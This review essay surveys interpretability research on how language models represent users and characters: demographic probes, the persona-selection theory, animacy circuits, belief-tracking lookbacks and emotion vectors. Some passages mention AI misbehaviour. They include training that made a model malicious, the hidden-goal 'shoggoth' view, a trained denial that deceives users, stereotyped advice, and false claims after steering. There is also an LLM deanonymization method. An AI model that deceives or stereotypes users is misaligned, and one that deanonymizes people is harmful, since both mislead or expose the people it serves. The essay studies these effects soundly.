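To test steering, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards two opposite values of the attribute and used GPT-4 to match each answer to its value. Guessing would succeed half the time. The control probes steered better but were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes, which fits what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. Success means the answer moved towards what GPT-4 classifies as typical of the group, so the test partly measures how stereotyped the answers became.

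Steering also changed the model's factual claims. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first mentioned direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it wrote that there were no direct flights. A participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary.

Nineteen people then talked to the model while a dashboard showed the probes' predictions. After six turns, the predictions of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female. This is the kind of evidence Harding's third condition requires, because the internal pattern and the advice were wrong about him in the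 same way.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, studied what prompts such guesses in Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and the small OLMo2-1B. They trained probes on prompts in which users stated their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and also mentioned somebody who differed from them, such as a rich neighbour, so a probe that merely detected the word "rich" would fail. In the three larger models, the probes ranked a user who had an attribute above one who lacked it more than 98% of the time.

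The same probes responded when users gave only a name, a job or a preference. In Magistral, the gender reading from first names matched the prediction from US records in 98.9% of comparisons, and the race reading from surnames matched in 98.4%. For jobs, the gender reading correlated with the actual share of women in the occupation (0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models), and the class reading correlated less closely with wages (0.40 to 0.70). Because OLMo's training data are public, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could also compare its gender readings with the share of women among the people described in the data as having each job or playing each sport. The correlation was close to 0.8 for both jobs and sports.

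Models' advice shows a similar pattern. When GPT-5's stored notes mentioned that a user liked sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male job of a pair 82.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for sports associated with women. Yet it declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". So training a model not to reason openly from gender did not stop gendered cues from affecting its answers. It is less certain whether the directions found by the probes cause this. Outside researchers cannot probe GPT-5, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's steering results for open models concern guesses about the user, such as a first name or the parents' country of origin, rather than career advice.

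### The assistant as a character

A chat transcript has a second writer for the model to predict, the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends Andreas's idea to this writer. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer, which would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations.

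If this is right, text that only describes an assistant should also change how the assistant behaves. Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though the training had included no examples of it doing so.

There is also evidence from activations, where some directions respond to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text. Adding these directions makes the assistant sarcastic or secretive. Another group found an "Assistant Axis", a direction with the assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. Pushing a model away from the assistant end makes it stop identifying as an AI. The pretrained versions of these models already have this axis, which is hard to explain if post-training builds the assistant from scratch. Marks and colleagues caution that current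 tools may detect reused patterns more easily than new ones.

The behavioural evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. A model that echoed common human phrasing without simulating any one character might say the same things. Assistants also behave in ways that no human character would. Claude Haiku 4.5 has called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then, in the same reply, correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a model portraying the assistant badly. They may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to refute if any strange behaviour can count as a bad portrayal.

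They are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and discuss several rival views:

- *Operating system*: the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
- *Shoggoth* (the name of an alien monster): the network has goals of its own and plays the assistant to serve them.
- *Router*: post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a liar, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The switch would deceive the user without any character lying.
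- *Actor*: another humanlike character is playing the assistant, and may distort the part.
- *Narrative*: the model is continuing a story, and in some stories a helpful assistant later turns bad.

One experiment tested whether the assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user was about to flip a coin. Heads would lead to an easy probability exercise, and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations, the pretrained version typically split evenly between the two. Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicts other people will write, which rules out the simplest view, that it changes only the assistant's own lines. The result doesn't settle which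 of the other views is right. On the shoggoth view, the underlying model could have preferences of its own, and on the operating system view, the assistant's traits could carry over to other characters.

### Traits or individuals?

A sceptic can accept most of these results and still deny that models represent individual writers. On this view, a model estimates separate traits (female, forties, nurse, annoyed) because each helps to predict the next word, and it would represent two writers with the same traits identically. The probe studies fit this view well. A name or a job seems to make the model represent the average of a group, which is also why the resulting advice is stereotyped.

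Naming an author may not count against it, because a combination of traits can be rare enough to fit only one person, as most full names do. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had models summarize the interests, writing style and personal details in people's posts, then search for matching profiles. In one test, they split each Reddit user's history in two by date and tried to match the halves. Across their three tests, the method found up to 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

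Representing an individual would also involve linking facts that are connected only by being about the same person. For example, two nurses might be the same age, come from the same town and write alike, but only one is allergic to penicillin, and none of their other traits predicts this. If a model represents the allergic nurse as an individual, recognising her writing should make it more likely to predict the allergy.

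Researchers could test this by training a model on posts by unnamed writers, including pairs matched on every trait that probes can detect. Each writer would mention an arbitrary fact, such as an allergy, in some posts but not in others. The matched writers would still need to differ in some way, such as an anecdote that only one of them retells, so that they could be told apart. The researchers would then show the model a new post containing the anecdote and check whether the model predicts that writer's allergy.

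A model could pass this test by associating the anecdote directly with the allergy, so the next step would be to vary the nurse's posts. Some training posts would link her anecdote to a second habit, and others would link the allergy to her but mention neither the anecdote nor the habit. If the second habit alone then leads the model to predict the allergy, the model has connected her posts through something other than a direct association. The researchers could then have her leave nursing and write in a different style. On the deflationary reading, the prediction should weaken as her traits change. If the model represents her as an individual, it should keep predicting the allergy and revise its estimate of her job. Finally, the researchers could remove the trait directions from the activations and swap what remains between the two nurses, to see whether the allergy prediction moves with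 it.

The answer may depend on how famous the writer is. A model already has a mechanism for recalling many unrelated facts about Barack Obama, so recognising his style could lead it to his name and then to those facts. A few dozen anonymous posts by a nurse may affect only what the model predicts about nurses.

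## Do models distinguish beings with minds from things?

A model could track a nurse's job, town and allergy the same way it tracks a car's make, age and mileage. To treat the nurse as having a mind, it would have to do something with her that it doesn't do with the car, such as separate what she believes from what is true. Researchers have found mechanisms inside language models that do some of this, but most are narrower than "having a mind", and some might work equally well for cars.

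### Agents and causes

Linguists use *animacy* to mean being alive, sentient or able to act on purpose. English nouns have no ending that marks it, but it affects which sentences make sense. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" needs a person next, while "The bridge was flooded by the" needs something like a storm.

Some early tests looked only at what models wrote. Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, gave seven models tests that psychologists had designed for people. In one story, a granny meets an apple pie at the market and chats with it about recipes. When people hear such a story, their brains respond strongly to the first mention of the pie and much less to later ones. Ranaldi and colleagues asked the models to rate, from 0 to 30, how surprising the story was. The ratings also fell as the story went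 on, though only the largest models ended up rating the pie about the same as a human confectioner. But these ratings are text the models wrote, so they don't show that the models' own predictions had adapted. Another test counted "Galileo is concealed by the horse" as a mistake and "Galileo is concealed by the woman" as correct, so it tested whether models distinguish people rather than living things in general.

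In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked inside GPT-2 Small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion weights, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They wrote thousands of paired openings, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". For each opening, they compared the model's average score for 400 to 450 nouns for people with its average score for a similar number of nouns for things and events. The model succeeded on a pair like this one if nouns for people scored higher after "examined" and nouns for things and events scored higher after "blinded". The models succeeded on 45 to 50% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The rest of the study used only the successful pairs, so it can't explain the failures.

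Punzo and colleagues looked for a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They ran the model on the "blinded" opening but replaced the signals on some connections with those from the "examined" opening. Suppose the model's preference for people is +2 after "examined" and −2 after "blinded", and the replacement raises −2 to +1.4. The chosen connections have then recovered 3.4 of the 4 points between the two openings, or 85%, which was the threshold for counting them as a circuit. In Qwen, 1.74% of the connections were enough, while the other models required 7 to 13%. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing. Removing the 20 most important connections from the full model left less than 10% of the effect in all four models, and removing other groups of 20 did no comparable damage.

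The circuit begins at the verb. Verbs that call for a person already have different activations from other verbs before the first layer, when the activation reflects little more than which word it is. The distinction therefore starts as a fact about vocabulary. The first feed-forward block passes the difference on, and later feed-forward blocks turn it into a preference for "officer" over "storm". Attention mostly moves information between positions.

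The circuits also work less well on other sentences. With openings from another dataset but the same nouns, they were right 70 to 95% of the time in three models, but only 33% in Qwen. When the researchers also replaced the nouns with names, the circuits were right only 5 to 52% of the time, while the full models scored 84 to 94%, so other parts of the network must handle some of what the circuits miss. All the "animate" nouns named people, so the study doesn't show whether the models would treat a dog as animate. It also doesn't show whether they distinguish beings that can feel, because a verb like "inspected" requires somebody who can act on purpose, which is only part of having a mind.

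A model might represent personhood more directly as a feature, one of the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from activations. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists a possible example in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to its label, the feature responds to language that stresses someone's humanity, especially where a text contrasts a person with an impersonal case or a pathogen. Such a feature might distinguish "Maria in bed four" from "the fracture in bed four".

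But a language model wrote that label, and another language model labelled the same feature "people". Automatic labels are guesses about what a sample of passages has in common. They can be too broad or too narrow, and nobody has to test them on passages where they would fail. The feature's page shows no passages to check the labels against, and the words the feature most promotes include "aci", "Enemies" and "mommy", which fit neither label well. Better evidence would come from comparing pairs of sentences about the same patient, one that names her and one that calls her a case, and then steering the model to see whether it starts to write about the case as a person.

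### False beliefs

Psychologists often test whether a child understands other minds with a false-belief task. The child watches somebody put an object in one place and leave, then sees the object moved. A child who understands other minds expects the person to look in the old place. The ability to track other people's mental states is usually called *theory of mind*.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a dispute over language models' scores on such tasks. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that GPT-4 couldn't have memorised them, and found that it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed how easily an earlier model, GPT-3.5, went wrong. In one task, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could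 see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic Large Language Models* that fairy tales, novels and film scripts serve as a large training set for theory of mind. They point out that "Little Red Riding Hood" is a false-belief task, since the girl doesn't know that the wolf has eaten her grandmother and taken her place in bed. Nobody has traced how a model acquires this ability from stories, though. Children develop it with far less language, but they also have joint attention, pretend play and people who talk to them about what others want.

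Since a model can pass or fail such a test for the wrong reasons, researchers turned to models' activations. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could detect both what a story character believed and what was true from an all-knowing point of view, which the researchers treated as the model's own belief. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found substantially changed the models' scores on theory-of-mind questions, so the models were using at least some of this information.

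Bortoletto and colleagues extended the work to more model families and sizes in the same year. According to van Duijn and colleagues' summary, codes for characters' beliefs became more reliable in larger models and in models with post-training. But rewording that should have made no difference disturbed these codes, while the code for the all-knowing view stayed fairly stable. A reworded message could therefore disturb a model's code for whether Maria knows the pharmacy has closed, but leave its code for the closure itself mostly intact. The all-knowing view also appeared in the earliest layers, and characters' beliefs only at middle depth. This makes sense if a model can take the facts of a story almost directly from the text but has to infer who missed what.

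### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can show that a belief is present in a model's activations, but not how the model computed it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole computation in very simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, it computes the answer in four steps.

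1. *Ordering labels.* The model marks Bob and Carla as the first and second character, the bottle and the cup as the first and second object, and beer and coffee as the first and second drink. Each label takes up a small part of the activation at its word and records only the order of appearance. The labels for characters and objects are at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
2. *Binding.* The model copies the labels "second character" and "second object" to the word "coffee", next to coffee's own label, "second drink". The word "beer" gets the labels for Bob and the bottle. These copies are in place in layers 33 to 38.
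3. *Binding lookback.* The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels also reach the last token of the prompt. Attention there finds the word that carries matching labels, which is "coffee". It brings back the label "second drink" but not the word itself.
4. *Answer lookback.* Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the label "second drink" to find "coffee" again, and this time it brings back the word.

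If the model fetches a label first and only then the word, copying the label into another story should make the model answer with the word that has that label there. To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another drink. They copied the activation at the last token of this story into the model while it was processing the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the copied activation already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories, because the copied activation contained only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

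They tested the binding step by swapping the order of the two sentences, so that "beer" came second and carried the labels for the second character and object. When they copied the activations at the drinks from the swapped story to the same words in the original, the model answered "beer" to the question about Carla's cup. Again, this worked best in the layers where binding happens according to the account. Changing the labels at the characters and objects while holding the activations at the drinks fixed had the same effect in layers 20 to 34.

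So far neither character has seen the other, so under the prompt's instructions, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that it contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model attaches another label to the sentence about who can see whom, then uses that label at later words to retrieve information about Carla, in a *visibility lookback*.

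To test this, they took activations from a story where Bob can see Carla and copied them into one where he can't. Copying only the activations of the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying only those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In between, neither worked alone, but copying both together did. We would expect this if the model matches a label in the visibility sentence with a copy in the question, because changing only one of them breaks the match. The lookback seems to fetch Carla's ordering label, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

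The main experiments used only template-based stories that the model had answered correctly. But Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism when they tested BigToM, a set of stories by other researchers, and two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The copied labels also produced the kind of wrong answers the account predicts, such as "beer", which word associations alone would have trouble explaining.

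### Would the same mechanism work for a camera?

Most of this mechanism isn't specific to minds. A model could use the same ordering labels to track which box contains which key. The visibility lookback seems more specific to belief, because it makes the answer about Bob depend on what he could see.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for where a model separates belief from fact. They used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model has to answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. In models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, they searched for small parts of the activation that would change the answer when copied from another prompt.

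Researchers found that one part of the model, which they call a slot, holds a colour but doesn't mark it as a belief or a fact. Changing a slot they had found through its effect on answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about the cup's real colour, with 89 to 95% of the effect. Another part, a router at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes the cup to be or with its real colour. When the researchers copied the router from a question about the facts into a question about Anna, the answer switched from "blue", her belief, to "red", the real colour. Both colours were in the original prompt, so the router had not carried over a colour from the other prompt.

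A model can infer what a character believes when the text doesn't state it. For example, if Anna saw Ben paint a cup blue but didn't see someone repaint it red, the model has to infer that she thinks the cup is blue. Changing whom Anna saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated her belief, changing what she saw had almost no effect on the answer.

The ability also depended on model size. Three models with 7 billion weights solved such problems regardless of the order of events, and three with 3 billion failed. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the last painter to act was the one Anna had seen, because it was partly repeating the most recent colour.

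These results are good evidence that larger models keep beliefs and facts apart, but weaker evidence that a model treats Anna as having a mind. Steele and colleagues say that, in a companion paper, they found the same slot-and-router arrangement for counterfactual, fictional and past situations. A model might then process "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it processes "Last year the cup was blue", which doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. A useful control would replace Anna with a security camera that recorded the cup before somebody repainted it. If the same router selected the camera's out-of-date colour, it would be a general device for keeping versions of the world apart. If it worked for people and animals but not for cameras, the case for a code specific to minds would be much stronger.

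The tests also only require models to name a colour or a drink, not to predict what Anna or Bob will do next. Van Duijn and colleagues suspect that models use their representations of beliefs mainly when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem. They propose changing a model's belief codes while it plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, where good moves depend on what the partner knows but nobody asks the model about that knowledge. They know of no study that has done this.

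### Agency and experience

In psychology, *mind perception* means regarding something as able to think, want, feel or suffer. In an influential 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, about 2,400 people compared 13 characters on 18 mental capacities. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in their answers. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, for example pain, fear or joy, and *agency* is the capacity to plan, judge and control oneself. A few of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how much a character's experience and agency can differ.

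| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Five-month-old baby | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Adult woman | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Other studies have found one dimension or three, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), but experience usually accounts for most of the variation and is what people use to judge whether something deserves moral consideration. People's views of machines are less settled. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that describing an AI as sentient can lead people to see more of a mind in it.

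The animacy circuit and the lookbacks concern acting and knowing, so they provide little evidence about experience. Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton, has tested more of what people mean by a mind. Her results are preliminary because they come from unpublished slides, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, and cover one old model, Llama-2-13B-Chat from 2023.

Metzgar had copies of the model talk to each other in 2,000 conversations on 40 topics. A prompt told one copy that its partner was either a human, with a name such as Gregory, or an AI, such as ChatGPT. The model's writing differed between the two conditions on 17 of 23 measures. It asked more questions, used more filler words and mentioned mental states more often with "human" partners, but was more polite to "AI" partners. In another 2,000 conversations, the prompt gave the model the phrase "a human" or "an AI" as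 a meaningless code word, and none of the measures differed.

Linear probes on the model's activations just before it replied identified the partner's label with up to 79.5% accuracy. For the code words, the best result was 55.0%, close to chance. The phrase alone doesn't explain the higher accuracy, but the names might, because the code-word prompts didn't include any. The probes could also be detecting differences in the conversation, since the model had already been writing differently to Gregory than to ChatGPT.

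Steering along the probes' directions changed 13 of 21 measures of the model's writing, and steering towards "human" produced more questions and more talk of mental states. But in one example, when asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, the steered model filled its answer with stage directions such as "giggle" and "blush", which looks more like imitation of a chatty person than attention to a listener's mind.

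To find out what the directions contain, Metzgar compared them with the model's activations for matched descriptions of humans and AIs. For agency, one description had a human choosing to take a risk, and its counterpart had an AI selecting a high-variance strategy. For all ten mental topics, including emotions and intentions, the probes' directions aligned with the human–AI difference more closely than with the difference between cells and subroutines or between round and angular shapes. The alignment was among the strongest for attention and social cognition. The descriptions of AIs also sound more technical, which could produce some of the alignment, though the directions aligned no better with the difference between formal and informal writing than with the shapes.

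The model's judgments about minds only partly matched people's. When Metzgar gave the 2007 survey to a version without post-training, its answers also yielded two dimensions, but these did not cleanly separate experience from agency. One correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of experience and at 0.50 with their ratings of agency, though with only 13 characters the second figure could be due to chance. The other dimension matched neither. This version may come closer to ranking characters by how much mind they have than to separating what they can feel from what they can do. If so, it would have trouble rating the baby, who can suffer a great deal but plan very little.

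In a related experiment, 23 people in a brain scanner talked to partners labelled human or AI, although all the partners were AI. They used more language about mental states with partners labelled AI, the opposite of what the model did. The model may therefore be reproducing how text about humans tends to sound, rather than how people behave when they think they are talking to a human.

### Comparison with human brains

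Another way to check a model's representation of animacy is to see how well it explains brain activity. For *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin, and then of 22 people listening to recordings of the stories. Parts of a listener's brain activity follow the speaker's, and the researchers asked which aspects of meaning help explain the match.

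Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, movement, animacy, emotion and socialness. Overall, the models' ratings predicted the link between speaker and listeners about as well as people's ratings did. But the dimensions were related to each other differently in the models' ratings than in people's, and the largest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness.

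Larger models generally came closer to people, but size helped less for some of these dimensions. Word-by-word ratings of animacy and emotion didn't clearly become more humanlike as model size increased. In the comparison with brain data, the overlap between models and people increased with size for animacy but not for emotion. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn these concepts partly by having bodies and living among others, which text can only describe.

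This finding doesn't contradict the circuit or belief-tracking results, because it rests on a different kind of evidence. The models rated single words without context and gave their ratings as text, and the researchers never examined the models' activations. A model could rate the word "father" oddly for animacy and still handle a father correctly in a story. The models studied are also older than current ones. But success at prediction doesn't prove that a model has a humanlike concept, since these models' ratings predicted the brain data about as well as people's ratings did while organising animacy differently.

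## How do models represent what someone feels?

The belief-tracking experiments test whether a model registers that Maria hasn't heard about the closed pharmacy, not whether it registers that she is in pain or frightened. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions representing 171 emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2025. They work at Anthropic, so they could read and change these activations, which outside researchers can't see.

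### Building an emotion vector

For each emotion word, Claude itself wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. This produced 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. A nervous athlete, for example, paces outside the coach's office and wipes his palms on his jeans.

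The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The emotion vector for "desperate" is the average over all the "desperate" stories minus the average over all the emotions. This is the same subtraction as in the injury example, with the other emotions in place of the uninjured people. Since the stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, topics such as evictions and fences should largely cancel out.

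The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the model's activations on dialogues that Claude had written to be emotionally flat. Emotion can't explain much of the variation in these activations, so they found the directions of greatest variation, enough to account for half of the total, and removed them from every emotion vector. The main findings also held without this step.

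They validated the vectors in several ways:

- They read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended feeling was there.
- They ran the vectors over a large collection of ordinary documents and chats. The passages with the strongest activations illustrated the right emotions.
- They converted the vectors into words. "Desperate" promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt", and "sad" promoted "grief" and "lonely".
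- They asked the model how an unspecified "he" feels and steered it with each vector, which made the matching emotion word more likely. When they steered it while asking what had just happened, it didn't recount events from the stories, so the vectors carry more than the stories' plots.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their *arousal*, how intense they are. The 171 vectors are arranged similarly. They differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounts for 26% of the variation. The next direction accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along the first direction correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions along the second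 correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, and expected that a much simpler model of word meaning might show something similar. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) gives some support for this. Hollowell applied the same procedure to the base version of Google's Gemma-2-27B, which has had no post-training, using 205,200 new stories from Claude. The main direction accounted for 26.7% of the variation and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72. That correlation was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. Arousal depended more on the layers, with its correlation rising from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the network. Hollowell still doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appeared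 only with the full set of 171 emotions and only in late layers.

Other studies of open models broadly agree. In 2025, researchers reported that models infer emotions mainly in their middle layers, that the arrangement of emotions becomes clearer in larger models, and that changing certain neurons and circuits changes the emotion a model expresses. One group found that the main dimensions looked more like valence and dominance than valence and arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found valence and arousal in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found emotions arranged in a circle in Llama 3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen3. But the results depend heavily on the method. Hollowell cites work in which differences in implementation reduced the correlation between studies to 0.02 to 0.03.

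If a model represents "grief" near "sad", that is only weak evidence that it represents what a particular person feels, because word associations alone would put the two close together. A better test uses messages whose wording suggests one emotion while the situation they describe suggests another.

### A cheerful message about an overdose

In one such test, a user writes that they feel really great, have just taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol), and are no longer in pain. They ask for help getting more Tylenol. A second version changes only the dose to 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening.

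The two messages differ by one digit. At that digit, the emotion vectors show no clear difference in the early layers. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, even though the speaker is cheerful. The difference is especially large at the last token before the assistant's reply.

Both messages contain "great" and "all my pain is gone", so a vector that only echoed emotional words would respond equally to both. The number 8,000 isn't frightening in itself, since it could be a number of steps walked. The model has to combine the number with the drug, and the vector's responses to the two messages differ in the layers where the model could have done so. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a similar test with a range of doses. The "afraid" vector became steadily more active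 as the dose became more dangerous, while "calm" became less active.

It is less clear whose terror this would be, since the user isn't afraid and the assistant hasn't replied yet. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity during the user's message as the model's assessment of the situation, and the activity just before the reply as preparation for a concerned answer. This means a model could register that Maria is in danger before she realises it herself, but also that an active "terrified" vector doesn't show that the model has attributed terror to anybody. A model that had only learned to associate very large doses of Tylenol with emergencies might respond the same way.

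### Does the model keep track of one person's feelings?

The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues showed this with eight user messages that call for a different emotion in the reply, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those just before the reply. The activations just before the reply also correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional tone (0.87) than those at the end of the message did (0.59). So the same vector can reflect the user's feelings at one token and the assistant's planned tone a few tokens later.

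A model can still connect a feeling to the person who has it. The researchers wrote 16 short texts in which one person feels one emotion, another person feels a different one, and a later sentence mentions both people again. Suppose Maria is calm, her sister is angry, and the later sentence refers to Maria as "her". At that word, the "calm" vector is barely active in the early layers but becomes active in later ones, while "angry" stays low. The model seems to retrieve Maria's emotion when the text mentions her again, much as Llama retrieved Carla's drink when a question required it. However, the texts name both emotions, so the test doesn't show that the model can infer a feeling that isn't stated.

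Human feelings usually last longer than this. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. To look for a representation of emotion that lasts in a similar way, Sofroniew and colleagues generated texts that began by giving a character one of 15 emotions. The character then showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The researchers trained a probe to identify the emotion from the model's activations on the character's words. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

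| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's feelings | 82.6% |

Despite its good scores, the probe barely responded to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the generated texts. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if the model has a lasting representation of a character's feelings, that representation is either more complicated than a direction or stored at earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

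In a narrower search, researchers used characters who hide what they feel and found directions for denying an emotion. The direction for denying anger activates when people say "I am not angry" despite having good reason to be. When the researchers steered the model with the direction for denying fear, a character whose creditor had threatened to kill him replied that he wasn't afraid of anything. These directions seem to represent hiding a feeling more than the feeling itself.

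### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, a model has to distinguish the two speakers' feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this with dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They calculated separate directions for each speaker's emotions, once during the person's turns and once during the assistant's.

The direction for the present speaker's fear was very similar whether the assistant or the person was speaking. The direction for the other speaker's fear was also very similar in both cases. But these two directions were nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles) to each other, so a probe for one speaker's fear is little help in detecting the other's.

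The two sets of directions nevertheless have a similar internal geometry. As an invented example, suppose the present speaker's fear is (1, 0, 0, 0) and their anger is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), while the other speaker's fear is (0, 0, 1, 0) and their anger is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Fear and anger have a similarity of 0.6 within each set, while every similarity between the sets is 0. The model would have two copies of the same arrangement in separate dimensions.

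Neither set is specific to the human or the assistant. When the researchers replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they got very similar directions. The vectors from the original stories were closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones. So the model seems to represent a fictional character's fear, the fear of a user who is writing, and fear that the assistant expresses in largely the same way. This finding also comes up in the dispute over whether concern for others can arise from training.

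The two kinds of direction had different effects when the researchers used them to steer the model's reply to a prompt containing only a greeting. With the present speaker's "afraid" direction, the model wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help, while with the other speaker's "afraid" direction, it told the user that they were safe. The other speaker's "angry" direction produced an apology. Not every reply made sense, since the other speaker's "surprised" direction led the model to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

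The other-speaker directions therefore seem to combine what the user feels with how to respond, even though the researchers labelled them only by the user's emotion and didn't build them from empathic replies. The similarities between individual emotions partly support this. The direction for the other speaker's anger is closest to the present speaker's "sorry", "guilty" and "docile" directions, with similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. The other speaker's fear is closest to "valiant", but "afraid" is also among the closest matches, which may reflect a feeling spreading from one speaker to the other. The other speaker's nervousness is closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", which would be unhelpful responses to a nervous person.

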